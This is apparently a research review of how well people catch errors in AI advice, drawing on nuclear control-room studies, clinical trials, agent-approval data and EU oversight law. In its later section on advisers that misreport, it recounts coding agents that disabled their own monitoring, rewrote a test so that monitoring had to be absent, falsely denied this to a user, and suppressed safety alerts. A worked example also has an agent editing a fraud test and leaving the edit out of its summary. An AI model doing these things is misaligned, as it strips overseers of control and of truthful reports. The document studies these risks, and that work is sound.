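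The citations made a large difference when CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer. Physicians who judged that no passage supported CORA kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one passage supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. No passage could have established a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians did not reliably distinguish a passage about the right disease or drug from one that contained the evidence they needed.

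These physicians did check, but they relied on evidence that could also fit a wrong answer, like an operator who confirms only the radiation reading on generator B.

The gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the citations may not have caused all of it. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged the passages more generously. To separate these effects, researchers would have to assign good and bad citations at random, as Chanda and colleagues propose.

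### How easily reviewers change their minds

The trauma clinicians often had an answer before the recommendation appeared, and the skin physicians always did. The counts in both studies therefore measure how often people changed their minds when they disagreed with the AI.

| | Trauma clinicians | Skin physicians |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right and the person started out wrong: changed to the right answer | 15 of 66 (23%) | 110 of 171 (64%) |
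| AI was wrong and the person started out right: changed to a wrong answer | 2 of 31 (6%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

The trauma clinicians look far better at resisting bad advice, but they also ignored most of the good advice. Signal detection theory can separate their judgment from their stubbornness. Its usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where *H* is the share of people who change their answer when the AI is right, *F* is the share who change it when the AI is wrong, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who changes answers equally often in both situations has a d′ of zero. It comes to about 0.77 for the trauma clinicians and 0.74 for the skin physicians. On these figures, the two groups were about equally good at telling right advice from wrong, and the trauma clinicians were simply harder to persuade. The estimate for the trauma clinicians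 is very rough, though, because it depends on two changed answers.

Time pressure could be one reason they were harder to persuade. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which non-experts in a hurry tended to stay with whichever answer came first. In one, people saw the AI's prediction first, and with more time they moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, they made their own decision first, and with more time they were more willing to accept the AI's advice.

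Having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice does not necessarily make them better at vetting it. Mastrianni and colleagues cite several studies in which this kind of procedure reduced acceptance of both correct and incorrect AI recommendations. It can still be worthwhile where wrong advice does much more harm than a missed good suggestion.

Reported rates of automation bias also depend heavily on what researchers count. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in tissue images, with AI support in 560 assessments. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of these, a rate the paper reports as about 7 percent. But the 560 include assessments where this error was impossible because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. By the same method, the skin physicians' rate would be 2 percent (17 of 736) instead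 of 35 percent.

Correct advice led the pathologists to fix only 29 judgments, so on this count the AI did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not change the 7 percent rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in the same specialty with a better result. With AI assistance, 477 of 5,264 readings changed from wrong to right, and more readings improved than worsened.

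### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

A language model can also explain its reasoning, which gives reviewers something to examine besides the answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested several forms of explanation with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scan images, with no time limit. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in place.

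Radiologists who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong diagnoses don't support their conclusion that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

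| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Followed it when diagnosis and explanation were right | Followed it when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses (figures for the first on the list) | 65% | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong AI diagnoses about as often when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave almost no explanation. They also accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was wrong (94.0 percent) as when it was right (90.8 percent). This suggests they did not judge the diagnoses mainly by the quality of the reasoning.

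Part of the gain arose because GPT-4 was right more often when the researchers asked it to reason step by step. But the step-by-step format still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for the correctness of the diagnoses and explanations, so the reasoning may have persuaded people to accept right answers they would otherwise have rejected.

Physicians did worst with the list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so physicians stop considering anything that isn't on it. That is plausible, and operators who used DISKET also searched more narrowly. But GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and not always the same ones, so one or two tempting wrong answers could have changed these percentages a lot. Some radiologists would also have reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own.

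*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

The evidence is slightly better for explanations that name specific features. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two online experiments with 705 members of the public. Participants decided whether emails were fraudulent or which of two species a sparrow belonged to, with help from an AI that was right on 8 of every 10 items. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw the features it had detected, such as time pressure in an email or a striped chest on a bird, and could check these against the full email or photograph. Bogani and colleagues mention no time limit.

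When the AI misjudged an email, people who saw the features were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only its answer. That difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and seeing the features did not significantly improve accuracy on the birds that the AI got wrong. These results modestly support the kind of explanation that the control room experiments favored, which names a few things the reviewer can verify.

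Bogani and colleagues also let some participants correct a feature and see whether the AI's answer changed. These participants used the option more often when the feature was wrong, as the designers intended. But about a third of them never used it, even though the most accurate participants earned a bonus.

### Approving the actions of an AI agent

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, and the reviewer may have to approve each step before it takes effect. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission in this way. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97 percent of these requests.

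That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most commands are safe. To test whether they are, Anthropic paid for a study with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers could check the request by reading it, and Anthropic mentions no time limit. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked it.

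By a rough calculation, this gives little protection. Suppose people also reject 3 percent of safe commands, the rate at which real users reject all requests. They would approve 97 percent of safe commands and 86.4 percent of dangerous ones. Approval would then lower the odds that a command is dangerous by only about a tenth, for example from 10 in 10,000 to about 9 in 10,000.

The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

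Real users might do better than the testers, who worked on a practice project where a destructive command could not harm anything they cared about. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual review works badly, because it published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous.

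Many users have also stopped reviewing some or all of the agent's commands. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks already off.

Users are much more critical of plans than of commands, rejecting 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work. Plans come up far less often than commands, and the person who set the task usually knows what they want. But users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic reports no test with errors planted in plans. The rejection rate therefore doesn't show what share of bad plans users catch, or whether they catch errors in plans better than in commands.

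None of these figures measures how well programmers review an agent's code. Programmers can run and test code, so they have more to check it against than someone reviewing a single command. But an agent can produce far more code than anyone has time to read closely.

Reviewers of long tasks may not find out until much later that an approval was a mistake. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied a similar problem with 26 video game players. Each player commanded a small air force with one AI adviser for attack and another for defense. Players could check the advice against the aircraft on the screen and had 30 seconds for each decision, but they saw the final score only at the end of the game. After a poor result, players often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure.

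### Does review improve on the AI alone?

Reviewers improve on an AI's accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Trials with physicians suggest that they often don't. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use conventional references, and half also had a language model. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

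Later trials found clearer benefits from AI assistance. *AI Consilium* reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient care tasks in a 2025 trial but took longer. It also reports that physicians in a 2026 trial made better diagnoses with AI, whether they saw its opinion before or after giving their own. Physicians with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone in either trial.

Physicians in the skin study were right in 82.6 percent of decisions. They would have been right in 87.5 percent (644 of 736) if they had accepted every answer from CORA. They reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, but a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right.

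Under the acceptance rule, the review still does more good than harm if following a wrong answer is more than about 2.2 times as harmful as rejecting a right one (67 divided by 31). Many medical errors would exceed that ratio, as would isolating the wrong steam generator. But a plant or hospital that counts all errors equally would conclude that it should remove the reviewer.

The models in these trials (GPT-4, GPT-4o and the open model Llama 4 Scout) were also much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, leaving reviewers with fewer errors to catch and more correct answers they could wrongly reject. It is not known whether the remaining mistakes would be easier or harder to spot.

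### Skill after regular use

A reviewer who relies on AI every day may gradually lose the skill to do the task alone, and with it the ability to recognize a wrong answer. None of these experiments could detect this loss, because each measured people over a short period rather than over months of regular use.

How the AI presents its help may affect what people learn. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made decisions about nutrition. Those who saw explanations without recommendations learned more than people without AI, but those who made a decision and then saw a recommendation did not. The participants were members of the public acquiring a skill, so the result is weak evidence about whether experts lose one.

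People still in training may never develop an independent standard for judging the AI. A surgical resident in the trauma study felt they were learning from the AI and expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency, despite having no idea how accurate it was.

To measure skill loss, researchers would need to test how the same people perform without AI before and after months of using it regularly. They would also need a comparison group that never had the AI, because performance can change for other reasons, such as a heavier workload or harder cases.

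## Which control room findings carry over to AI review

A control room finding holds elsewhere only if the conditions that produced it are also present there. In the broken-tube example, comparing the water levels exposes the wrong message because the level gauges work independently of the software. Someone who knows about an AI agent's work only from the agent's own summary has nothing independent to compare it with. Other findings depend on much less demanding conditions. The AutoCAMS students followed a wrong diagnosis after a run of right ones, which probably requires only an adviser that is usually right and a check that takes some effort.

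### Inside and outside the control loop

A mistake by an AI system in a nuclear plant could affect the reactor within seconds or go unnoticed for months, depending on where the plant uses the system. Bye distinguishes between uses inside and outside the *control loop*, which contains everything that directly influences the state of the plant in real time, including the operators. Software that filters alarms or suggests a diagnosis is inside the loop, while software that searches incident reports or helps engineers plan maintenance is outside it. Users of software outside the loop normally have time to study the output before anyone acts on it.

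By this definition, someone who approves an agent's commands on a live system is inside the loop, while a programmer reading finished code is outside it. The control room experiments are closer to the job of approving commands. But people outside the loop also accept wrong advice. The physicians in Pakistan did so with more than 12 minutes per case, so extra time removes only one cause of error.

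A tool can also move from outside the loop to inside it. Bye gives the example of a search tool for incident reports that a plant later connects to the operators' advisory system. Software companies do something similar when they let an assistant that used to suggest code also deploy it. The reviewer's screen may look the same, but a mistake now takes effect much sooner.

### What the reviewer can check against

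Operators have instruments that the advisory system doesn't control. These instruments aren't fully independent of the system, because one faulty sensor can feed both the software and the panel, but a crew can usually find another reading relevant to the same fault.

Whether AI reviewers have anything similar depends on the task. A programmer can read every changed line and run the program, but a manager who receives an agent's account of three hours of work sees only what the agent included. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents AgentMonBench, a test of whether monitoring software can find the important choices an agent did not point out to the user and locate evidence that lets the user verify them. This is a sensible target because the evidence gives the reviewer something to check besides the agent's account.

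Evidence counts as independent only if the agent can't change it. A log or test that the agent can edit doesn't qualify, just as a sensor reading doesn't qualify if the advisory software has replaced it.

Plant faults also obey known physics, which is how ecological displays can reveal a fault nobody foresaw. Some AI output has similar constraints, such as accounts that must balance or table rows that must add up to the total. But a contract summary can leave out the most important clause without breaking any such rule. The research on ecological displays is therefore most useful for reviewing structured or numerical work and offers little help with prose or plans.

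Bye asks whether there can be human oversight without human insight. He doubts that anyone can explain the inner workings of an AI system to its users, but thinks it may be possible to give them the reasons for its conclusions.

Idaho's operators diagnosed the leaking pump seal from the pump's pressures, without needing to know how the fault detection program worked. People seem able to oversee a system they don't understand if they understand the task and can see the results for themselves. If they can't see the results in time, they seem to need insight into the system instead.

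That kind of insight is getting harder to obtain for at least one leading model. Researchers can look for problems in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but OpenAI reports in safety documentation quoted by Gizmodo that this reasoning is substantially harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier models.

### Training, workload and feedback

Regulators license control room crews, who then practice responding to faults on simulators. Nobody needs a comparable license to review AI output, and some reviewers have never done the work they are checking.

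Some findings depend less on operators' expertise than others. The AutoCAMS results came from students with a few hours of training, so they don't depend on having a license. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* also found that its simulator tasks put comparable mental demands on students and experts. The crews in the 1994 emergencies, however, rejected unsuitable steps because they knew why the plant was behaving as it was, so an untrained reviewer has no reason to expect the same success.

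Volume is another difference. Alarm floods are rare in a plant, but a reviewer of AI output may face a flood every day. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes persuasion experiments in which AI systems replied in less than a second and averaged 294 words, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds and averaged 54 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs more than a minute to read an average AI reply.

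*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human approval of every decision the strongest and slowest form of oversight, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. An organization can reduce the number people review by having another AI system screen the work first. OpenAI does this with the coding agents its own employees use, according to AINews. Reviewers then have time to examine each case that reaches them, but they never see the bad actions the screening system misses.

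Reviewers of AI recommendations can get worse or better feedback than plant operators. If a crew isolates the wrong steam generator, the level in the leaking one keeps rising, and the crew can discover the mistake within minutes. A bad hiring recommendation may not come to light for years, and if the reviewer rejects a good candidate, the mistake may never be discovered. But programmers can get test results in seconds, and may see more outcomes in a week than an operator sees in years of real emergencies. They can learn where an AI system tends to fail, if the tests cover those failures.

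### Automatic protection behind the reviewer

Bye objects to how AI engineers talk about accuracy. A system that answers correctly 94 percent of the time may be good enough for some purposes, but nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million.

The two figures measure different things, since most wrong answers would not cause an accident. But suppose every wrong answer is dangerous. If the adviser is wrong 6 percent of the time and the reviewer misses 30 percent of its errors, then 1.8 percent of its recommendations are errors that get through. To bring accidents down to one in a million recommendations, automatic protection must fail in no more than one in 18,000 of those cases. Even if the reviewer missed only 1 percent of errors, the limit would be one in 600.

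So a reviewer alone cannot come close to the nuclear standard, and most of the safety has to come from the protection behind them. The calculation also assumes that this protection fails independently of the adviser. Bye points to a proposal along these lines by Winther, in which a plant could use AI safely even if the AI is unsafe, because the safety case rests on traditional systems that run in parallel.

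A reactor protection system acts before the crew has to decide anything. AI review often has no such layer, or a weaker one. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a service that watches agents for actions their users did not intend, warns developers that the service works asynchronously. An action may already be complete when the monitor identifies a problem, and stopping the request doesn't undo it.

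A reactor also has a known state it can be returned to, although it still needs cooling after a trip, while software may have no such state. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database can leave some records in the old system and others in the new one, which may be worse than finishing or never starting. A company can design its systems with limits and a way to return to a known state, but unlike in a nuclear plant, these may not exist unless someone decides to add them.

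### Advisers more able than their reviewers

Older plant aids were narrow. PRO-AID could detect a small leak early, but the crew knew far more about the plant as a whole. A modern AI system may be better than its reviewer at the entire task.

This weakens one remedy for careless checking, which is to have people form their own answer first. Suppose the AI is right 99 percent of the time, the reviewer working alone is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the AI is right in 39.6 percent of cases, and only the reviewer is right in 0.6 percent, so when exactly one of them is right, it is the AI 66 times out of 67. A disagreement then gives the reviewer almost no reason to doubt the AI, and reviewers who learn this will probably stop objecting.

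Human reviewers can still contribute if checking an answer is easier than producing it. Someone who could not write a program may be able to test whether it gives the right output. But checking a long-term business plan can be as hard as writing one.

Reviewers in this position also need someone else to establish how good the system is. Bye distinguishes the user's trust from the system's *trustworthiness*. Engineers who say that people can trust an algorithm usually mean that it is trustworthy.

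Bye considers confining a system one way to show that it is trustworthy. He describes a machine learning program that controlled the level in a chemical tank where a conventional controller could not be used. Engineers can test such a program for its intended use because its inputs and outputs are limited. A language model that accepts any text and can propose almost any action is much harder to test this way. Limiting the actions it may propose would help, but it would also make the model less useful.

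### Advisers that persuade or misreport

Idaho's software could give a wrong diagnosis but could not defend it, so an operator who doubted the diagnosis could only look for evidence elsewhere. A language model can respond to every objection and produce a fluent case for a wrong conclusion.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well AI persuades people in 18,978 text conversations, most about British policy issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation with an AI or a human. The AI moved opinions further than every group of humans. It beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points.

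The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. When the researchers restricted the AI to messages about as long and as slow as the debaters', it did no better than coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

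These figures do not predict how often an AI system would persuade a reviewer to make a bad decision. The participants were members of the public discussing politics, nobody asked them to verify anything, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. Reviewers often know the subject and can consult records. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger of AI persuading human auditors but did not test it.

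Their result suggests a simple precaution: limit how much an AI system may write in support of its own recommendation. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which matters more, and someone would have to test the limit with real reviewers. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less reassuring for review than for politics, because an approval takes effect straight away.

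An adviser can also misreport what it has done. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents OpenAI disclosed that October. In one, an agent migrating a program removed its monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user it had not.

Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the agent had already been instructed never to disable the monitor. It handed the job to a second agent but told it only to keep monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents treated this as permission to drop monitoring. They also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. The first agent didn't mention the monitor when it reported that the work was complete, and it made its false denial when the user asked directly.

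In the other incident, a researcher had told an agent searching Slack, a workplace chat service, not to post there. The agent eventually treated this instruction as a reason to suppress safety alerts, and a second agent working under it emptied the alerts' recipient lists. The researcher learned only that no messages had been sent, which was true.

Two incidents don't show how common this behavior is. OpenAI thinks the behavior could be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, but has no "satisfying explanation" yet. The motive matters for predicting what such agents will do next, but the answer given to the user who asked about the monitor was equally misleading whatever caused it.

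Plant instruments can mislead people too, as the relief valve's indicator did in the 1994 experiments. But that indicator didn't affect the pressure gauge, so a crew could compare the two. In the OpenAI case, the agents had changed both the program and the test, and the report came from one of them, so all the evidence that agreed with the report came from the agents. The user could have found the truth by reading the changed lines, but asking the agent was no check.

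No control room experiment gave operators an adviser that could argue with them or tamper with the evidence, so the older research cannot show how well people would handle one.

### The findings side by side

| Control room finding | What it depends on | Status for AI review |
|---|---|---|
| People follow wrong advice after a run of right advice | The adviser is usually right, and checking takes effort | Met. Reviewers of AI output make the same mistake |
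| A reading that would differ if the advice were wrong can expose the error | Evidence that the adviser cannot select or change | Met if reviewers see original records, but not if they see only the AI's report |
| Displays based on physical laws can reveal unforeseen faults | Laws that hold during every fault | Met for accounts and similar work, mostly not for prose or plans |
| Crews do better when they can see what small automatic devices are doing | An accurate display of simple, familiar automation | Doubtful. An agent is more complex, and its account may be incomplete or false |
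| Practice on failures helps people catch later ones | Later failures resemble the practiced ones | Possible, but a new model may fail in new ways |
| A second checker may add little | Both checkers use the same evidence or influence each other | Met, including when the second checker is an AI system reading the same report |
| One overall reliability figure can mislead | Reliability differs between situations | Met. Late or missing feedback makes better figures hard to collect |
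| Licensed crews often cope with procedures that don't fit | Knowledge of the plant, drills, colleagues and independent instruments | Usually not met in full |
| More automation makes it harder to take over after a failure | Unclear, since Wickens and colleagues and Jamieson and Skraaning dispute when it happens | Unsettled |
| The reactor core can stay safe even if the crew misreads a fault | Automatic protection and a known safe state | Met only where someone has built them |

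The discouraging findings generally carry over to AI review better than the encouraging ones. People tend to accept wrong advice from a good adviser in a wide range of conditions, whereas the successes of licensed crews depended on many things that AI reviewers may lack. Practice on failures is the main exception, because it worked with students and an organization can arrange it.

Several researchers stress the continuity with older work on automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the "irony of automation" to AI agents: the more capable the system, the harder it is for a person to step in reliably. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observes that users can keep approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention to them. The AutoCAMS students did something very similar when they opened every reading but missed what it showed. Sellen and Horvitz of Microsoft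 draw on aviation to warn that AI can reduce people's vigilance and erode their skills. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) applies the idea of levels of automation to teams of people and AI.

Mariners expect similar problems. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed 66 mariners and nautical students, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Respondents worried that officers would stop thinking for themselves and that faulty sensors or false GPS signals would lead to wrong advice. The survey showed them only correct advice, so it records their concerns but not how they would respond to wrong advice.

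Bye makes the most general argument for continuity between AI and other automation. Most modern methods for estimating human error start from the person's role, so he thinks they can still be used when AI gives the advice. He suspects that AI may add no kinds of failure beyond those of other automation, because the human's role in relation to the technology is what matters.

There are good reasons to doubt that control room findings carry over to AI review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the standard forms of oversight assume a classifier that passes its output to a human. An agent acts, perhaps many times, before anyone reads its output. An analyst could also describe the false denial at OpenAI as an operator receiving bad information, but that label doesn't indicate how often this will happen or whether a second source will also give bad information.

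After twenty years of realistic simulator studies, Jamieson and Skraaning question how well general models predict what happens in complex work, even in their own field, and prefer to build and test prototypes. If results from students in a microworld are an uncertain guide to licensed crews, they are at least as uncertain a guide to people reviewing legal documents. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming with Generative AI*, Feigh (2025) traces research on working with generative AI back to the older fields but still asks what is new about it.

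There is a strong case that control room findings about people's attention carry over to AI review, because experiments on AI review have found the same errors. The case is much weaker for the remedies, which depend on the reviewer's surroundings.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

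- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

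None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

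The amended law also narrows what counts as a safety component, one of the grounds for classifying a system as high-risk. A system that only assists users or optimizes performance does not qualify. A provider that describes its plant advisory software purely as user assistance might therefore avoid Article 14, even if operators rely on the software in an emergency.

The control room evidence supports some of the requirements better than others. Separate confirmation by two people is well founded if neither person influences the other. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since every AutoCAMS student who had an aid knew it could be wrong. The stop button works only if the system has a safe state and someone presses the button in time.

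*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an argument that overseers are effective only if they have causal power (they can change the outcome), epistemic access (they know what they need to know), self-control (they can act on their own judgment) and fitting intentions (they want to reduce the risk). Article 14 deals mainly with the first two. It sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a system could have every feature the article lists and still have overseers who approve nearly everything.

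### An agent proposes a change to a live system

Suppose an online shop's payments start failing one night. An AI agent finds that the fraud check is responding too slowly and proposes to let a payment through if the check takes longer than two seconds. The agent adds in its summary that all tests pass. The engineer on call has approved the agent's last 40 changes without any known problem.

The diagnosis is right but the action is bad, because it lets criminals through whenever the check is slow. The agent has also edited the test that required every payment to pass the check, and the summary leaves this out.

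The engineer's situation is the one in the first row of the table. Even if all 40 earlier changes were correct, that record is consistent with an error rate of up to about 7 percent. At that rate, the odds that the next change is right are only 13 to 1. If unscreened payments would do 40 times as much harm as an hour's delay, the engineer should not approve the change without checking it. The odds may be worse if most of the earlier changes were routine and none affected security.

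The engineer needs to read the changed lines, including those in the tests. The fraud check's response times would confirm the diagnosis but show nothing about the action. A rule that money received must equal payments accepted would not help, because fraudulent payments satisfy it too. A longer explanation from the agent would not help either if it left out the same edit.

A second AI system that read only the summary would probably approve the change too. A colleague could add more by first asking which payments would now go through unscreened. But an engineer working alone at night has no crew, and may never have practiced on a case where the agent diagnosed the fault correctly but chose the wrong remedy. If the agent normally handles such faults by itself, the engineer may also struggle to take over, though the control room evidence on this is disputed.

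The shop might try the change on 1 percent of payments first, with an automatic reversal if failures rise. This would catch many bad changes, but this one would reduce failures, so the trial would look like a success. The fraud would appear weeks later, when cardholders disputed the charges, and reversing the change would not recover the money. A rule that blocks every payment without a fraud result would work better, if it ran in a separate system that the agent could not edit. Some payments would keep failing until morning, but the engineer's mistake could not let an unscreened payment through.

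## Testing a review arrangement before relying on it

The online shop relied on its engineer to catch a bad change but had never tested whether its engineers could. American regulators expect a company that designs a nuclear control room to show on a simulator that crews can do the work the design gives them. This test, called integrated system validation, is a useful model for anyone who plans to rely on people to review AI output.

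### Integrated system validation

The NRC describes the method in NUREG-0711, its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012). The company tests equipment, software, procedures and people together, normally on a full-scope simulator. The participants must be licensed operators rather than instructors or engineers, because they have to resemble the people who will use the control room. The company excludes its own designers, anyone who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews with a reputation for being especially good. The people who run the test must have had no part in the design.

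The scenarios include instrument failures, accidents and heavy workloads, as well as tasks that the procedures do not fully cover. The NRC's example is detecting a broken steam generator tube when the radiation monitors have also failed. The crew has to infer the break from slight changes in pressure and level that could have other causes. The guidance warns against choosing too many scenarios that are familiar, easy to stage or certain to end well. It also calls for situations meant to provoke human errors, to test whether crews recover from them.

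For each scenario, the company states before testing which measures decide whether the design passes and what their limits are. A limit can come from an engineering calculation, the performance of an existing control room or several earlier ones, or expert judgment. Other measures, which the guidance calls diagnostic, help explain a failure but don't decide the result.

If crews fall short on a pass/fail measure, the company has to fix the problem before it accepts the design. It tests the fix, generally with the method that exposed the problem, and checks that the fix has not created new problems. Under separate wording for approving new designs, the NRC accepts a scenario if crews meet the criteria on the first run or after the company has fixed the failures.

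In *Integrated System Validation* (1997), O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues developed criteria for an earlier edition of this guidance. Under these criteria, performance counts as unacceptable until the company shows otherwise. A small or badly run test often misses real problems, so if the company only had to report finding none, a poor test would improve its chances of approval.

Simulator validation tests too few crews to establish a very low error rate, but it does show whether representative people can handle a demanding set of events. Most organizations don't know this much about the people who review their AI's recommendations.

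### Which errors to seed

An organization can test its reviewers with *seeded errors*, wrong recommendations that testers insert on purpose. The earlier experiments suggest several kinds to include, because people who learn to catch one kind may still miss another. The test also needs right recommendations that look wrong. Without them, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything, or everything that looks odd.

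The shop could write its cases in pairs:

| Kind of error | Seeded error | Right recommendation that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | The agent blames the fraud check, but the bank's connection is slow | The fraud check really is slow, and an unrelated alarm about the bank is also on |
| Bad action after a right diagnosis | Slow payments go through without a fraud check | Slow payments go to a second fraud check, which looks like a bypass in the code |
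| Misleading omission | The agent weakens a payment test and leaves this out of its summary | The agent leaves out a harmless edit to the same test, made because a supplier renamed a field |
| False input | A broken counter shows no orders, so the agent shuts down servers that customers are using | Orders really have stopped for planned maintenance, and the agent shuts down idle servers |

An engineer who rejects every change to a payment test would catch the planted omission but also reject the harmless change paired with it. To get both right, the engineer has to read the changed lines. Most of the other recommendations in the review trial should be ordinary and correct, as they are at work.

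The shop can't test every kind of change equally well. Guidance in the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* concentrates human factors reviews on what matters most to safety. By the same reasoning, the shop should put most of its seeded errors in changes to payments and security, and few in minor changes such as a button's color.

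### How rare to make them, and what to tell reviewers

Suppose the shop has 30 engineers who each review 20 changes a day, and the agent gets 1 change in 1,000 wrong. Each engineer meets a real error about once every ten weeks. If the shop seeded errors at that rate, it would need about two years to collect 299 results. At 1 in 100, it would need only ten weeks, but each engineer would see a seeded error every week. The engineers would probably become more alert, like the AutoCAMS students who had already seen their aid fail.

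A seeded error also trains the engineer who notices it or hears about it afterward. The first one each engineer meets, after weeks of ordinary work, is therefore the best guide to how the review arrangement performs without seeding.

The shop could give each engineer one such error, then seed errors more often and compare the results. If engineers do much better on the later errors, the shop has learned that frequent errors keep them careful. It could continue the seeding permanently, but the good results would last only as long as the seeding continued.

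Reviewers should know that they will be tested, but not when. Secret testing could damage their trust in the employer once they found out. But a specific warning distorts the results. O'Hara and colleagues give the example of telling a crew to be careful because the procedures may mislead them at some point. That warning may produce behavior that the events alone would not. During tests, the shop's engineers should get the same general warning about the agent's mistakes that they get in their normal work.

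If the test runs during ordinary work, a separate control that the agent cannot edit has to stop any seeded change an engineer approves. Engineers also need a rule to treat every suspicious change as real, or someone will eventually dismiss a genuine attack as a drill.

### When students can stand in for experts

Because professional reviewers are expensive, an organization may want to test students or junior staff instead. The NRC's Human Performance Test Facility has compared student novices with former operators from commercial plants or the navy.

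Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1*, report experiments with about 150 students and 18 former operators. An experimenter playing the senior operator led them through three kinds of task: checking the state of a valve or light, watching a gauge for five minutes and reporting each change, and finding a control and operating it. Some students used a mouse, while the other students and the former operators used touchscreens.

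| | Students with a mouse | Students with touchscreens | Former operators with touchscreens (two roles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge changes missed | 28% | 43% | 44% and 59% |
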